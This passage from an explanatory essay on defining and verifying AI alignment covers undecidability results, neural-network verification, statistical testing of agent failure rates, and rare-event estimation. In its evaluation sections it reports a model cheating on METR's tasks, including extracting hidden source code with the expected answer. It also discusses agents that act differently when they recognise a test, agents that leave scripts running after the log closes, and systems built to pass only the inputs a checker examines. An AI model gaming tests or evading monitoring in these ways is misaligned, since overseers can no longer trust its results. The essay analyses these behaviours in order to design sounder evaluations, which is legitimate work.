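| Lower bound for any method | MN² log(1/ε) bits | 27 bits |
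| Lower bound for a restricted class of methods | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 860 million bits |
| Upper bound | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 8.6 billion messages |

The quantity ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, and the example sets it to 0.1. In the restricted class, each bit can shift the probabilities only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs. Nayebi argues that this describes realistic communication. He measures the lower bounds in bits but the upper bound in messages, and a message could be a number with infinitely many digits. But he shows that the upper bound also holds when the agents only report in each message whether an estimate is high, medium or low.

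The term N²D comes from counting how often messages can refine the agents' knowledge. Each agent's knowledge divides the D states into groups, and the agent can't tell apart the states within a group. When a message surprises an agent, the agent splits one of its groups into smaller ones. Each agent can do this fewer than D times, so the N agents can make fewer than ND splits in total. While they still disagree, it takes on the order of N messages to guarantee another split, which gives a total on the order of N²D messages. By then the agents can construct shared starting beliefs, and the second term gives the number of messages needed to shrink the remaining disagreement.

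Agents with a common prior, meaning that they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before learning anything, can skip the stage that requires the most communication. Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such agents can agree about one quantity with high probability after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For ε = 0.1, that is around 100 bits. Most of the communication in Nayebi's upper bound therefore comes from the agents' different priors, and there is little reason to expect people and AI systems to share a prior.

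Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. His most general lower bound supports this only if the number of values is astronomical. Ten agents with 1,000 values and ε = 0.01 would need about 660,000 bits, again ignoring the constant, or 83 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The stronger bound grows with the number of states but covers fewer methods, and both bounds describe specially constructed hard cases. In response to complaints about idealisation, Nayebi argues that his agents are perfectly rational and cooperative, so real ones would do worse. This is a fair answer to doubts about the agents, but real tasks may be much easier than the ones in his proofs.

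He also proves that agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D. He infers from this that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. In the construction, the agents' beliefs differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially with D. A definition with a tolerance above zero can usually allow differences that small, unless a single failure would be catastrophic.

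His practical advice is sound even if the theorems don't require it. He recommends having fewer objectives or giving some of them priority, and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. If a permission depends on only three of the 30 features, its author must consider eight cases instead of a billion. The requirement that every pair must agree is another assumption to drop, because an agent can follow an operator's rules without sharing her estimate of how good they are.

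### Zero tolerance

Many people want a definition of alignment to require that a system never does something harmful. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that one broad kind of training can't achieve this.

A language model gives each possible output y a probability P(y|x) after a prompt x. Training is support-preserving if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards:

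P(y|x) > 0 ⇒ P′(y|x) > 0

where P′ is the trained model. Dutt and colleagues include RLHF in this category as long as it doesn't set any probability to exactly zero. Their theorem assumes that training multiplies the probability of each harmful output by some positive factor. If the original model had any chance of producing a harmful output after a given prompt, the trained model does too. The proof is short, because adding up positive probabilities multiplied by positive factors always gives a positive total.

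The theorem's conclusion nearly restates its assumption, and it allows the remaining probability to be arbitrarily small. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr) before rescaling the total to 1. The reward r is 0 for safe outputs and −1 for harmful ones, and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. With β = 3, the harmful share falls to about 0.05%, which is already within the scope definition's tolerance. With β = 10, it falls to about one in 2.2 million. Real training won't match this calculation exactly, because a reward model will give some harmful outputs a good score, but the theorem doesn't prevent training from making the harmful share this small.

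An author can therefore keep this kind of training and drop the demand for zero, as the scope definition does. If one failure would be intolerable, the author should instead drop support preservation and make the action unavailable. An agent without a password for the payments system can't log in with one, whatever its output probabilities. The guarantee then depends on the agent having no other way in, which is an engineering assumption like the sealed environment discussed earlier.

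### Adding an order of priority

Version 3 assumes a single operator who writes all the permissions, which avoids conflicts only because nobody else has a say. Version 4 allows several people to grant permissions and states whose decision prevails:

> An agent is aligned on a set of tasks if it completes its task in at least 80% of its runs and acts outside its permissions in at most 0.1% of them. Before each run, the operator ranks the people who may grant permissions, and each of them writes rules that permit or forbid operations. If two people's rules conflict, the higher-ranked person's rule applies. If one person's rules conflict, the rule that forbids the operation applies. The operator also writes a check that the result must pass for the task to count as complete. An agent that does nothing must fail this check.

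The definition of "action" is unchanged, and an action that no line covers is still outside the permissions.

Suppose the operator ranks Ben first, then Ann, then Carol. Ben forbids changes to the billing code after 18:00. Ann permits repairs at any time, and Carol permits calls to her phone until 22:00. If the agent finds the fault at 19:00 on Friday, it may not repair it, because Ben's rule overrides Ann's. It may phone Carol, since neither Ben nor Ann has forbidden that. If it finds the fault at 23:00, it may do neither and has to wait.

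This rule gives up Arrow's condition against dictators, because Ben prevails wherever he has written a line, even if the other two disagree. Voting on each operation would also avoid circles, because the only options are permit and forbid, but two people could tie. A fixed ranking seems reasonable inside a company, where Ben is answerable for the results. It would be much harder to justify in a definition of alignment with humanity's values, because someone would have to rank the whole population.

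The ranking can also make a task impossible. If Ben forbids both the repair and all messages, the agent can neither fix the fault nor report which permission it lacks, so no agent could complete the task without overstepping. Before using the definition, the operator should find at least one permitted sequence of actions that would pass the check for each kind of task.

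## Limits on deciding whether a system meets the definition

An agent can meet version 4 of the scope definition even if no one can show that it does, because whether it is aligned depends only on how it behaves. The definition is decidable for a class of systems if a single procedure, given any system in the class, always finishes and correctly determines whether that system meets the definition. An impossibility theorem about decidability limits our ability to recognise aligned systems. It doesn't prove that they can't exist, though an author who confuses alignment with decidability may read it that way.

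### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to features of their code such as the number of lines, which can be counted. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever acts outside its allowed set, which is close to the scope definition.

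Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Suppose a program H could decide this correctly in every case. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "yes" and stopping if it is "no". When D is given its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

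A checker that could decide, for any agent, whether it meets version 4 would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and any input w.
2. Build an agent that first completes its task within its permissions. It then works through P on w in its private reasoning, which doesn't count as an action. If P ever finishes, the agent deletes the backups, which no rule permits.
3. Run the checker on this agent. If P never finishes, the agent never oversteps, so it meets the definition. If P finishes, the agent oversteps in every run and fails.
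4. The checker's verdict therefore shows whether P finishes, which no program can always determine.

The 0.1% tolerance doesn't help, because this agent's failure rate is either 0% or 100%.

The theorem does not rule out procedures that work on a smaller class of programs, or that sometimes output "don't know". For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never delete a backup. For any single agent, either the procedure that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct, and the hard part is finding out which.

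Some programs meet a definition even though their verifiers can't prove it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A developer could build an agent that searches for a contradiction in its verifiers' axioms and deletes the backups if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the backups are safe, but the verifiers can't prove this from those axioms. The example is contrived, and developers can avoid the problem by not building such an agent.

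### A claimed conflict between safety and generality

In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws much stronger conclusions. He argues that no method of certifying a general AI system can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound method never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one runs in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

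Giving up soundness, completeness or speed makes the other two easier to get. A checker that rejects everything is sound and fast. Trying every case of a finite system is sound and complete, but could take longer than the age of the universe. Compilers often give up completeness by rejecting some programs that would have run correctly.

Gumbau Mezquita uses results by Rice and Gödel for systems with unlimited inputs, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem for finite ones. For any program, we can write a logical sentence describing a grid in which each row records the program's memory at one moment and some row shows that the program has stopped. A finite grid can fit this description only if the program halts. So no procedure can decide whether sentences of this kind hold in every finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite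 computers.

Exhaustive checking can decide whether one fixed finite system meets the definition. But the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

He then considers systems that modify themselves. A function Φ turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x), and he asks whether the change preserves the verdict:

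x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe

Let Φ(x) be the system that x becomes after its next change. If the behaviour of Φ(x) depends only on the behaviour of x, then whether Φ(x) is safe is a question about the behaviour of x. Rice's theorem applies to this question if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can predict whether a system already certified as safe will stay safe after its next change. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate, and he no longer considers such a system general.

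This conclusion doesn't follow, because it concerns only programs we already know are safe, while the theorem is about all programs. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is "safe" if it produces an output for every input, and Φ turns a program into one that produces an output for at most one input. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program that was safe before. Some self-modifications are unpredictable, for instance when a program switches to a part of its code that has never run. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem need not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes.

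### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem, so they want developers to build systems out of parts with proven properties instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. If the parts have a property and every permitted way of combining them preserves it, developers can build any number of systems that have it.

Their main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. The developer can then add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces it with a harmless default if it breaks the rules. The combined system never releases an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network does. This guarantee depends on how accurately the judge detects violations, and the system won't be much use if it returns the default most of the time.

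Running a network in a loop can remove the guarantee. An agent may call a language model again and again until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time:

U = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that eventually exceeds any reward. The counter seems much safer. The cost stops an agent only if it really pursues the reward that its developers wrote, which is the question of inner alignment, whereas the counter works whatever the agent is pursuing.

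Their claim that halting makes alignment decidable holds only if the developer also limits the input. An agent could read a number n, run a program P for n steps, and delete the backups if P has finished by then. Every run would halt, but some value of n would lead to a deletion exactly when P halts, so a checker for agents like this would again solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues do limit the input in their main example, where every input is L bits long and there are 2ᴸ cases to check. They acknowledge that this may be far too many to check in practice.

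Gumbau Mezquita replies that halting only moves the difficulty, because someone might certify one finite system, very slowly, but they can't certify all finite systems, and a self-modifying system could become any of them. He is right that certification would be slow. His other point matters less to an operator who wants to certify one agent on one company's computers. If the agent has fixed time and memory, any changes it makes to itself happen inside one finite system, so an exhaustive check would include them.

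The standard theorems rule out a universal checker and imply that some finite cases are very hard. The conflict between safety and generality depends on Gumbau Mezquita's definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to be Turing-complete (able to run any program given enough memory) and to modify itself without restriction. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) similarly derive undecidable behaviour from a level of expressiveness that they presume general intelligence needs.

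A Turing-complete system can still have provable limits. For example, a computer that can run any program will never send an email if a filter removes every email before it leaves the machine. Unrestricted self-modification is a harder case because the system could delete the filter. But it would be strange to require that ability for general intelligence, since humans can't rewrite their own brains at will.

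Rice's theorem applies more naturally to agents than to the models inside them, and even then only if we ignore the limits on a real computer's memory. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer that calculates with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even if it writes out its reasoning, but that an agent that combines such transformers with memory and simple tools in a loop can be. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers alone can be Turing-complete, but it doesn't assume that they round to a fixed precision.

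### Checking finite networks

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a finite network with inputs of a fixed size, but checking one can still be extremely slow. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Here a solution is an input that makes the network misbehave.

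We can see why this is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the goal is to make all of them true at once. Nobody knows a fast method for every such puzzle. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a network can calculate this clause as

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 when c is true and a and b are false, and 1 for the other seven combinations. The network's inputs could also be fractions between 0 and 1, so the network must detect them. The sum ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) equals 0.5 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes every clause equal 1 and every such sum equal 0.5 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

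For any input, each ReLU is either on or off. If someone guesses which ones are on, the rest of the problem is linear and a computer can solve it quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

Verifiers can often skip most of these patterns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which calculates upper and lower bounds on the numbers inside the network. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off, the tool has only one case to consider for that ReLU. Otherwise, it can split the problem in two and calculate tighter bounds for each half.

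*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the competition grew to eleven in 2026. The 2026 benchmarks included VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although a team can enter a benchmark without solving it. Some large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. The benchmark questions are also narrow, such as whether a classifier gives the same result after a very slight change to one particular image.

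Even a correct proof may not exactly describe the network that people run, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers. Earlier competitions allowed small rounding errors in counterexamples, so one tool could prove that no bad input existed while another found an input that counted as a counterexample only because of the allowance. Ladner and colleagues fixed this problem in 2026, but they note that rounding can still change the verdict very close to a boundary.

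Language models add a difficulty because their inputs have no fixed length. Many safety checks amount to deciding whether any text makes the model produce a forbidden output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this kind of problem is undecidable for some idealised transformers. It becomes decidable if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number, but remains intractable in the worst case. Limiting the length of the text also makes it decidable, and NP-complete if we measure the difficulty against that length.

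Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. They prove that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to answer it can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, because a small transformer can check a very large count. For each n, they construct a transformer whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is a 309-digit number when n = 10.

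Such a transformer would pass every test that anyone could run, yet some text would make it output "yes". But no computer could store that text, so an author who limits the length of inputs can safely ignore it. Verification is still not easy with this limit, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of current tools.

### Restricting the question

The author of a definition can make it easier to decide in four ways:

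| Choice | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the systems | Accept only agents whose actions all pass through a filter | Excludes agents that behave well without one |
| Restrict the property | Ask whether an action is on a list, not whether it will cause harm | A harmful action on the list passes |
| Restrict the inputs | Cover only short tasks and short runs | Supports no claim about longer ones |
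| Accept probabilistic evidence | Estimate the failure rate from a sample of runs | The verdict may be wrong |

Another way to restrict the systems is to require an agent to supply a proof that each action is safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the agent then can't take a safe action whose proof is too long.

The scope definition already restricts the property to be decided. Großmann cites a 2021 result by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Deciding whether a list covers an action is much easier because it doesn't require predicting the action's consequences.

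Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying safety remains intractable even with a tolerance for error. But he counts a system as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any input, so his result doesn't rule out estimating a failure rate.

Version 4 of the scope definition sets no limit on the length of a run, which is why the halting argument worked against it. Version 5 adds this clause:

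A run lasts at most two hours. When it ends, the operator's software stops everything the agent started and closes the log of the agent's actions. The agent has acted outside its permissions if the log contains an action that those permissions do not cover.

The limit has to be a time limit because an agent with a limited number of actions could still reason forever between two of them. The software has to stop everything the agent started, or the agent could leave behind a script that acts after the log has closed. Stopping everything is inconvenient if the agent restarted the test server, because the operator then has to start it again herself. Two hours is too short for some jobs, but she can choose a longer limit as long as she sets it beforehand.

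An agent might start a program on an outside computer that the operator can't switch off. The log would show this if it is complete and the agent can't alter it, and the clause's author should list both assumptions.

A program can easily judge a finished run by comparing each logged action with each rule. With 5,000 actions and 200 rules, this takes at most a million comparisons. The method works only if every rule is decidable. "The agent may install a program that will never crash" is not, because checking it in general would require solving the halting problem. A decidable alternative is "The agent may install a program that has passed its tests."

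Whether the agent meets the definition across all possible runs is also decidable in principle, but there are too many runs to check. At 8 bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible task descriptions of 1,000 characters, a number with more than 2,400 digits. In practice, the operator has to estimate the failure rate from a sample.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any checker that examines a limited set of inputs, there is a system that passes by behaving well on those inputs and badly on the rest. However, he constructs the system after fixing which inputs the checker will examine. The operator can avoid this by choosing the test inputs at random after the system is finished.

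## How much evidence a claim of alignment needs

Suppose the operator draws 3,000 tasks at random, runs her finished agent once on each, and finds no overstep in any of the logs. The agent may still overstep occasionally, but she can rule out high failure rates. If it oversteps with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 4.97%. An agent that oversteps in more than 0.1% of its runs would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To find the bound for any number of clean runs, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to

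p = 3/n

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

Version 5 of the scope definition allows runs of up to two hours. On one machine, 3,000 runs could take 250 days, and three million could take nearly 700 years. The operator can run many copies of the agent at once, but few operators could afford to test for a failure rate of one in a million.

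The 95% describes how reliably the test catches bad agents, not how likely this particular agent is to be good. If a company tests 100 agents that each overstep in just over 0.1% of runs, about five will pass. A developer who keeps retesting one such agent has a 51% chance of getting at least one clean batch in 14 attempts. The operator therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt.

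Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that oversteps in 6 runs out of 10,000 comfortably meets the definition but has only a 17% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to overstep in only about one run in 58,000. The operator can allow some failures if she does more runs. With 33,000 runs and a limit of 23 failures, the agent that oversteps in 6 runs out of 10,000 would pass about 80% of the time, and one that oversteps in 0.1% of runs would still pass less than 5% of the time. But she has to compare the tolerance with the upper bound on the failure rate, not the observed rate. Ten failures in 10,000 runs is an observed rate of 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.17%.

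### What the bound assumes

The calculation counts every run as independent evidence. Suppose the operator has only 30 different tasks and runs the agent 100 times on each. If each task makes the agent overstep either every time or never, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Runs can also affect each other if they share a server that an earlier run has changed, or if copies of the agent exchange messages.

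The test tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. If a password has expired in 1% of real tasks, and the agent oversteps in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 0.5%, five times the tolerance. Yet the agent could pass every run of a test that leaves out expired passwords. Even when the tasks are realistic, the results don't represent the agent's normal behaviour if it recognises the test and acts differently.

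An operator can allow for a limited mismatch between the test and real work. If no kind of task is more than five times as common in real work as in the test, the failure rate in real work is at most five times the rate in the test. In that case, 15,000 runs without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.02% in the test and 0.1% in real work. This doesn't help with kinds of task that the test omits.

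A clean log is evidence only if the people or programs checking it would have noticed an overstep. If they miss half of all oversteps, 3,000 clean logs support an upper bound of only 0.2% on the rate of oversteps.

### Testing on new requirements

A single failure rate can hide a serious weakness, because good results on common tasks outweigh bad results on rare ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars that learn by imitating people. Model A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B, but handles rare hazards much worse. If the developer compares their average errors, model A may seem the better driver.

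Their framework, Aligned-PAC, replaces the single average with many separate requirements. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of how many examples a learning system needs. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ):

- The loss ℓ scores the system's behaviour on one example, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.
- The distribution D is the source of the examples.
- The threshold τ is the highest acceptable average loss.

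For the billing agent, the loss could be 1 if a run includes an overstep and 0 otherwise, the distribution could be tasks with an expired password, and the threshold could be 0.001. An agent gets no extra credit for doing better than a threshold, so it can't make up for failing this requirement by excelling at another.

Nobody can list every requirement that matters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead assume that requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The developer trains the system on some of them and then checks whether its success extends to new ones. For a system h, let r(h) be its average loss on a requirement. Its risk on a distribution Q of requirements is

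R(h; Q) = E[ max(0, r(h) − τ)² ]

This is the average squared amount by which h exceeds the thresholds. The mis-alignment gap compares the risk on all requirements with the risk on the training ones:

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; training requirements)

A large gap means the training results made the system look better than it is. A small gap doesn't show alignment on its own, because a system that breaks every requirement as badly in training as outside it has a gap of zero.

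Theorem 1 gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer draws N new requirements and tests the system on k examples of each, then does the same with N draws from the training requirements, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives N = 3,506 new requirements, k = 10 examples per draw and 70,120 examples in all. With this many requirements, chance in which ones are chosen moves each risk estimate by at most 0.025. A system that exactly meets a threshold will also sometimes exceed it by chance in a small sample, and the squared excess is counted as risk. With 10 examples per draw, this adds at most 0.025. Each risk estimate is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two estimates is within 0.1 of the true difference.

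An error of 0.1 can hide a large excess because the risk is a squared quantity. Suppose an agent meets all its training requirements and exceeds every other threshold by 0.3. Its gap is 0.3² = 0.09, which this test can't reliably distinguish from zero. If the thresholds are 0.001, that agent oversteps in 30.1% of runs on every new requirement. To guarantee detecting an excess of 0.01, the developer would need an error below 0.0001, which by the formula takes about 3.5 billion new requirements.

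Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an improved estimator, which makes many assessments with a single example each and corrects them with a few that use more examples. The total number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. But the constants in their proof are large. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimator needs about 4.05 million examples, 58 times as many as the simple method, and over a million new requirements. It needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below roughly 0.0015, at which point both need around 20 billion. Tuning the constants could probably reduce these numbers.

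A third procedure in the paper seems much more useful for judging an agent. It accepts a system only if the system passes every requirement in the sample. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), the developer can be 95% confident that the system exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements. This test would almost certainly reject the agent that exceeds every threshold by 0.3.

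An operator could combine this idea with the zero-failure test. If the agent oversteps on a requirement in more than 0.1% of runs, she has at least an even chance of seeing an overstep in 693 runs. If she tests 60 randomly chosen requirements this way (41,580 runs in total) and sees no oversteps, she can be 95% confident that the agent's rate is above 0.1% on at most a tenth of all requirements.

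All of these guarantees depend on T, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct it so that it represents what people want. They note that a thousand near-copies of one requirement would add little. An AI system could write the requirements, but it might share blind spots with the system under test. They also don't know how many requirements a system must be trained on before it also satisfies new ones. These are large gaps, since the original difficulty was writing down what people want. The framework makes the task easier to divide, because many people can each contribute a requirement without agreeing on a complete specification.

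### Three scores for one model

More runs don't help if people disagree about what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

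GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
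|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

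The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. Repeating the tasks would narrow the intervals, but the three treatments would still measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. Counting it as success measures what the model can get past the scoring program, which might interest someone worried about sabotage. Leaving out the tasks on which the model cheated would estimate what an honest version of it could do, but only if those tasks were otherwise like the rest. That seems unlikely, since a model probably cheats more often on tasks it can't otherwise do.

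METR warns that a model's cheating rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A developer could therefore lower the rate by rewriting the instructions without changing the model, so the rate alone is not a reliable measure of alignment.

One way to check construct validity is to compare a test with other measures of the same quality. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is weaker evidence than an independent measurement, because the scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

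An author should fix the scoring rule in advance, as with the target, so that nobody can choose whichever of three numbers they prefer. Even a rule fixed in advance may measure the wrong thing.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Sampling is least useful for the failures that people fear most, because these may be too rare to appear in any test. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate their probability by analysing the model's internal calculations.

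ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. But this method works only if the conditions are independent. If they all had the same cause, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

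ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from a model's structure, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a program outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would lead to the estimate that the program nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would include those 100 results but would not extend them to other inputs without an explanation of why the program outputs 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its researchers also work from a partial definition.

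In an early test on language models with one, two or four layers, Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token, which is a word or part of one. They used 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

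Two methods for estimating how often a model gives a rare output are importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling tests the model on inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for how much more often those inputs were used. If the tester makes an input 1,000 times as common as usual, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal state on many ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme states would occur. One version splits each of n states into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 recorded states. The estimate may be wrong if the two parts aren't independent.

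Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. ARC remains interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which may be very hard.

The scoring rule matters here too. Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

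*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common steps. Under a score that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the n² method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. But the n² method tends to overestimate, so it could win under a score that mainly penalised underestimates. That score gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 to one ten times too high. Such a score makes sense for someone checking for catastrophes, who would usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger.

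They also criticise the earlier evaluation for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

ARC's most impressive result so far is an algorithm that estimates a neural network's average output without using samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes this distribution, using the result from the layer before, until it reaches the output. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the means and covariances and continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

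The algorithm was tested on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695.

However, these networks are untrained, unlike real models. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make some departures from the bell curve much more important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version that Wu and colleagues tested did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small models, including one with only 432 parameters. ARC says just matching sampling on most of the larger models would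 be a major breakthrough.

ARC is also running a public contest, hosted by AIcrowd, to improve ARC's methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The current phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd describes the goal of handling trained networks as "remarkably hard".

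Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the failure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher lists "something to align to" among the missing ingredients, meaning a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs. He says he and his colleagues have spent very little time on this recently. The scope definition could supply such a function for one narrow property. But for now, an operator can only find out how often her agent oversteps by running it and counting the violations.

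### Adding an evidence clause

Version 5 gives failure rates without specifying which runs they cover or what would justify a claim to meet them. Version 6 adds:

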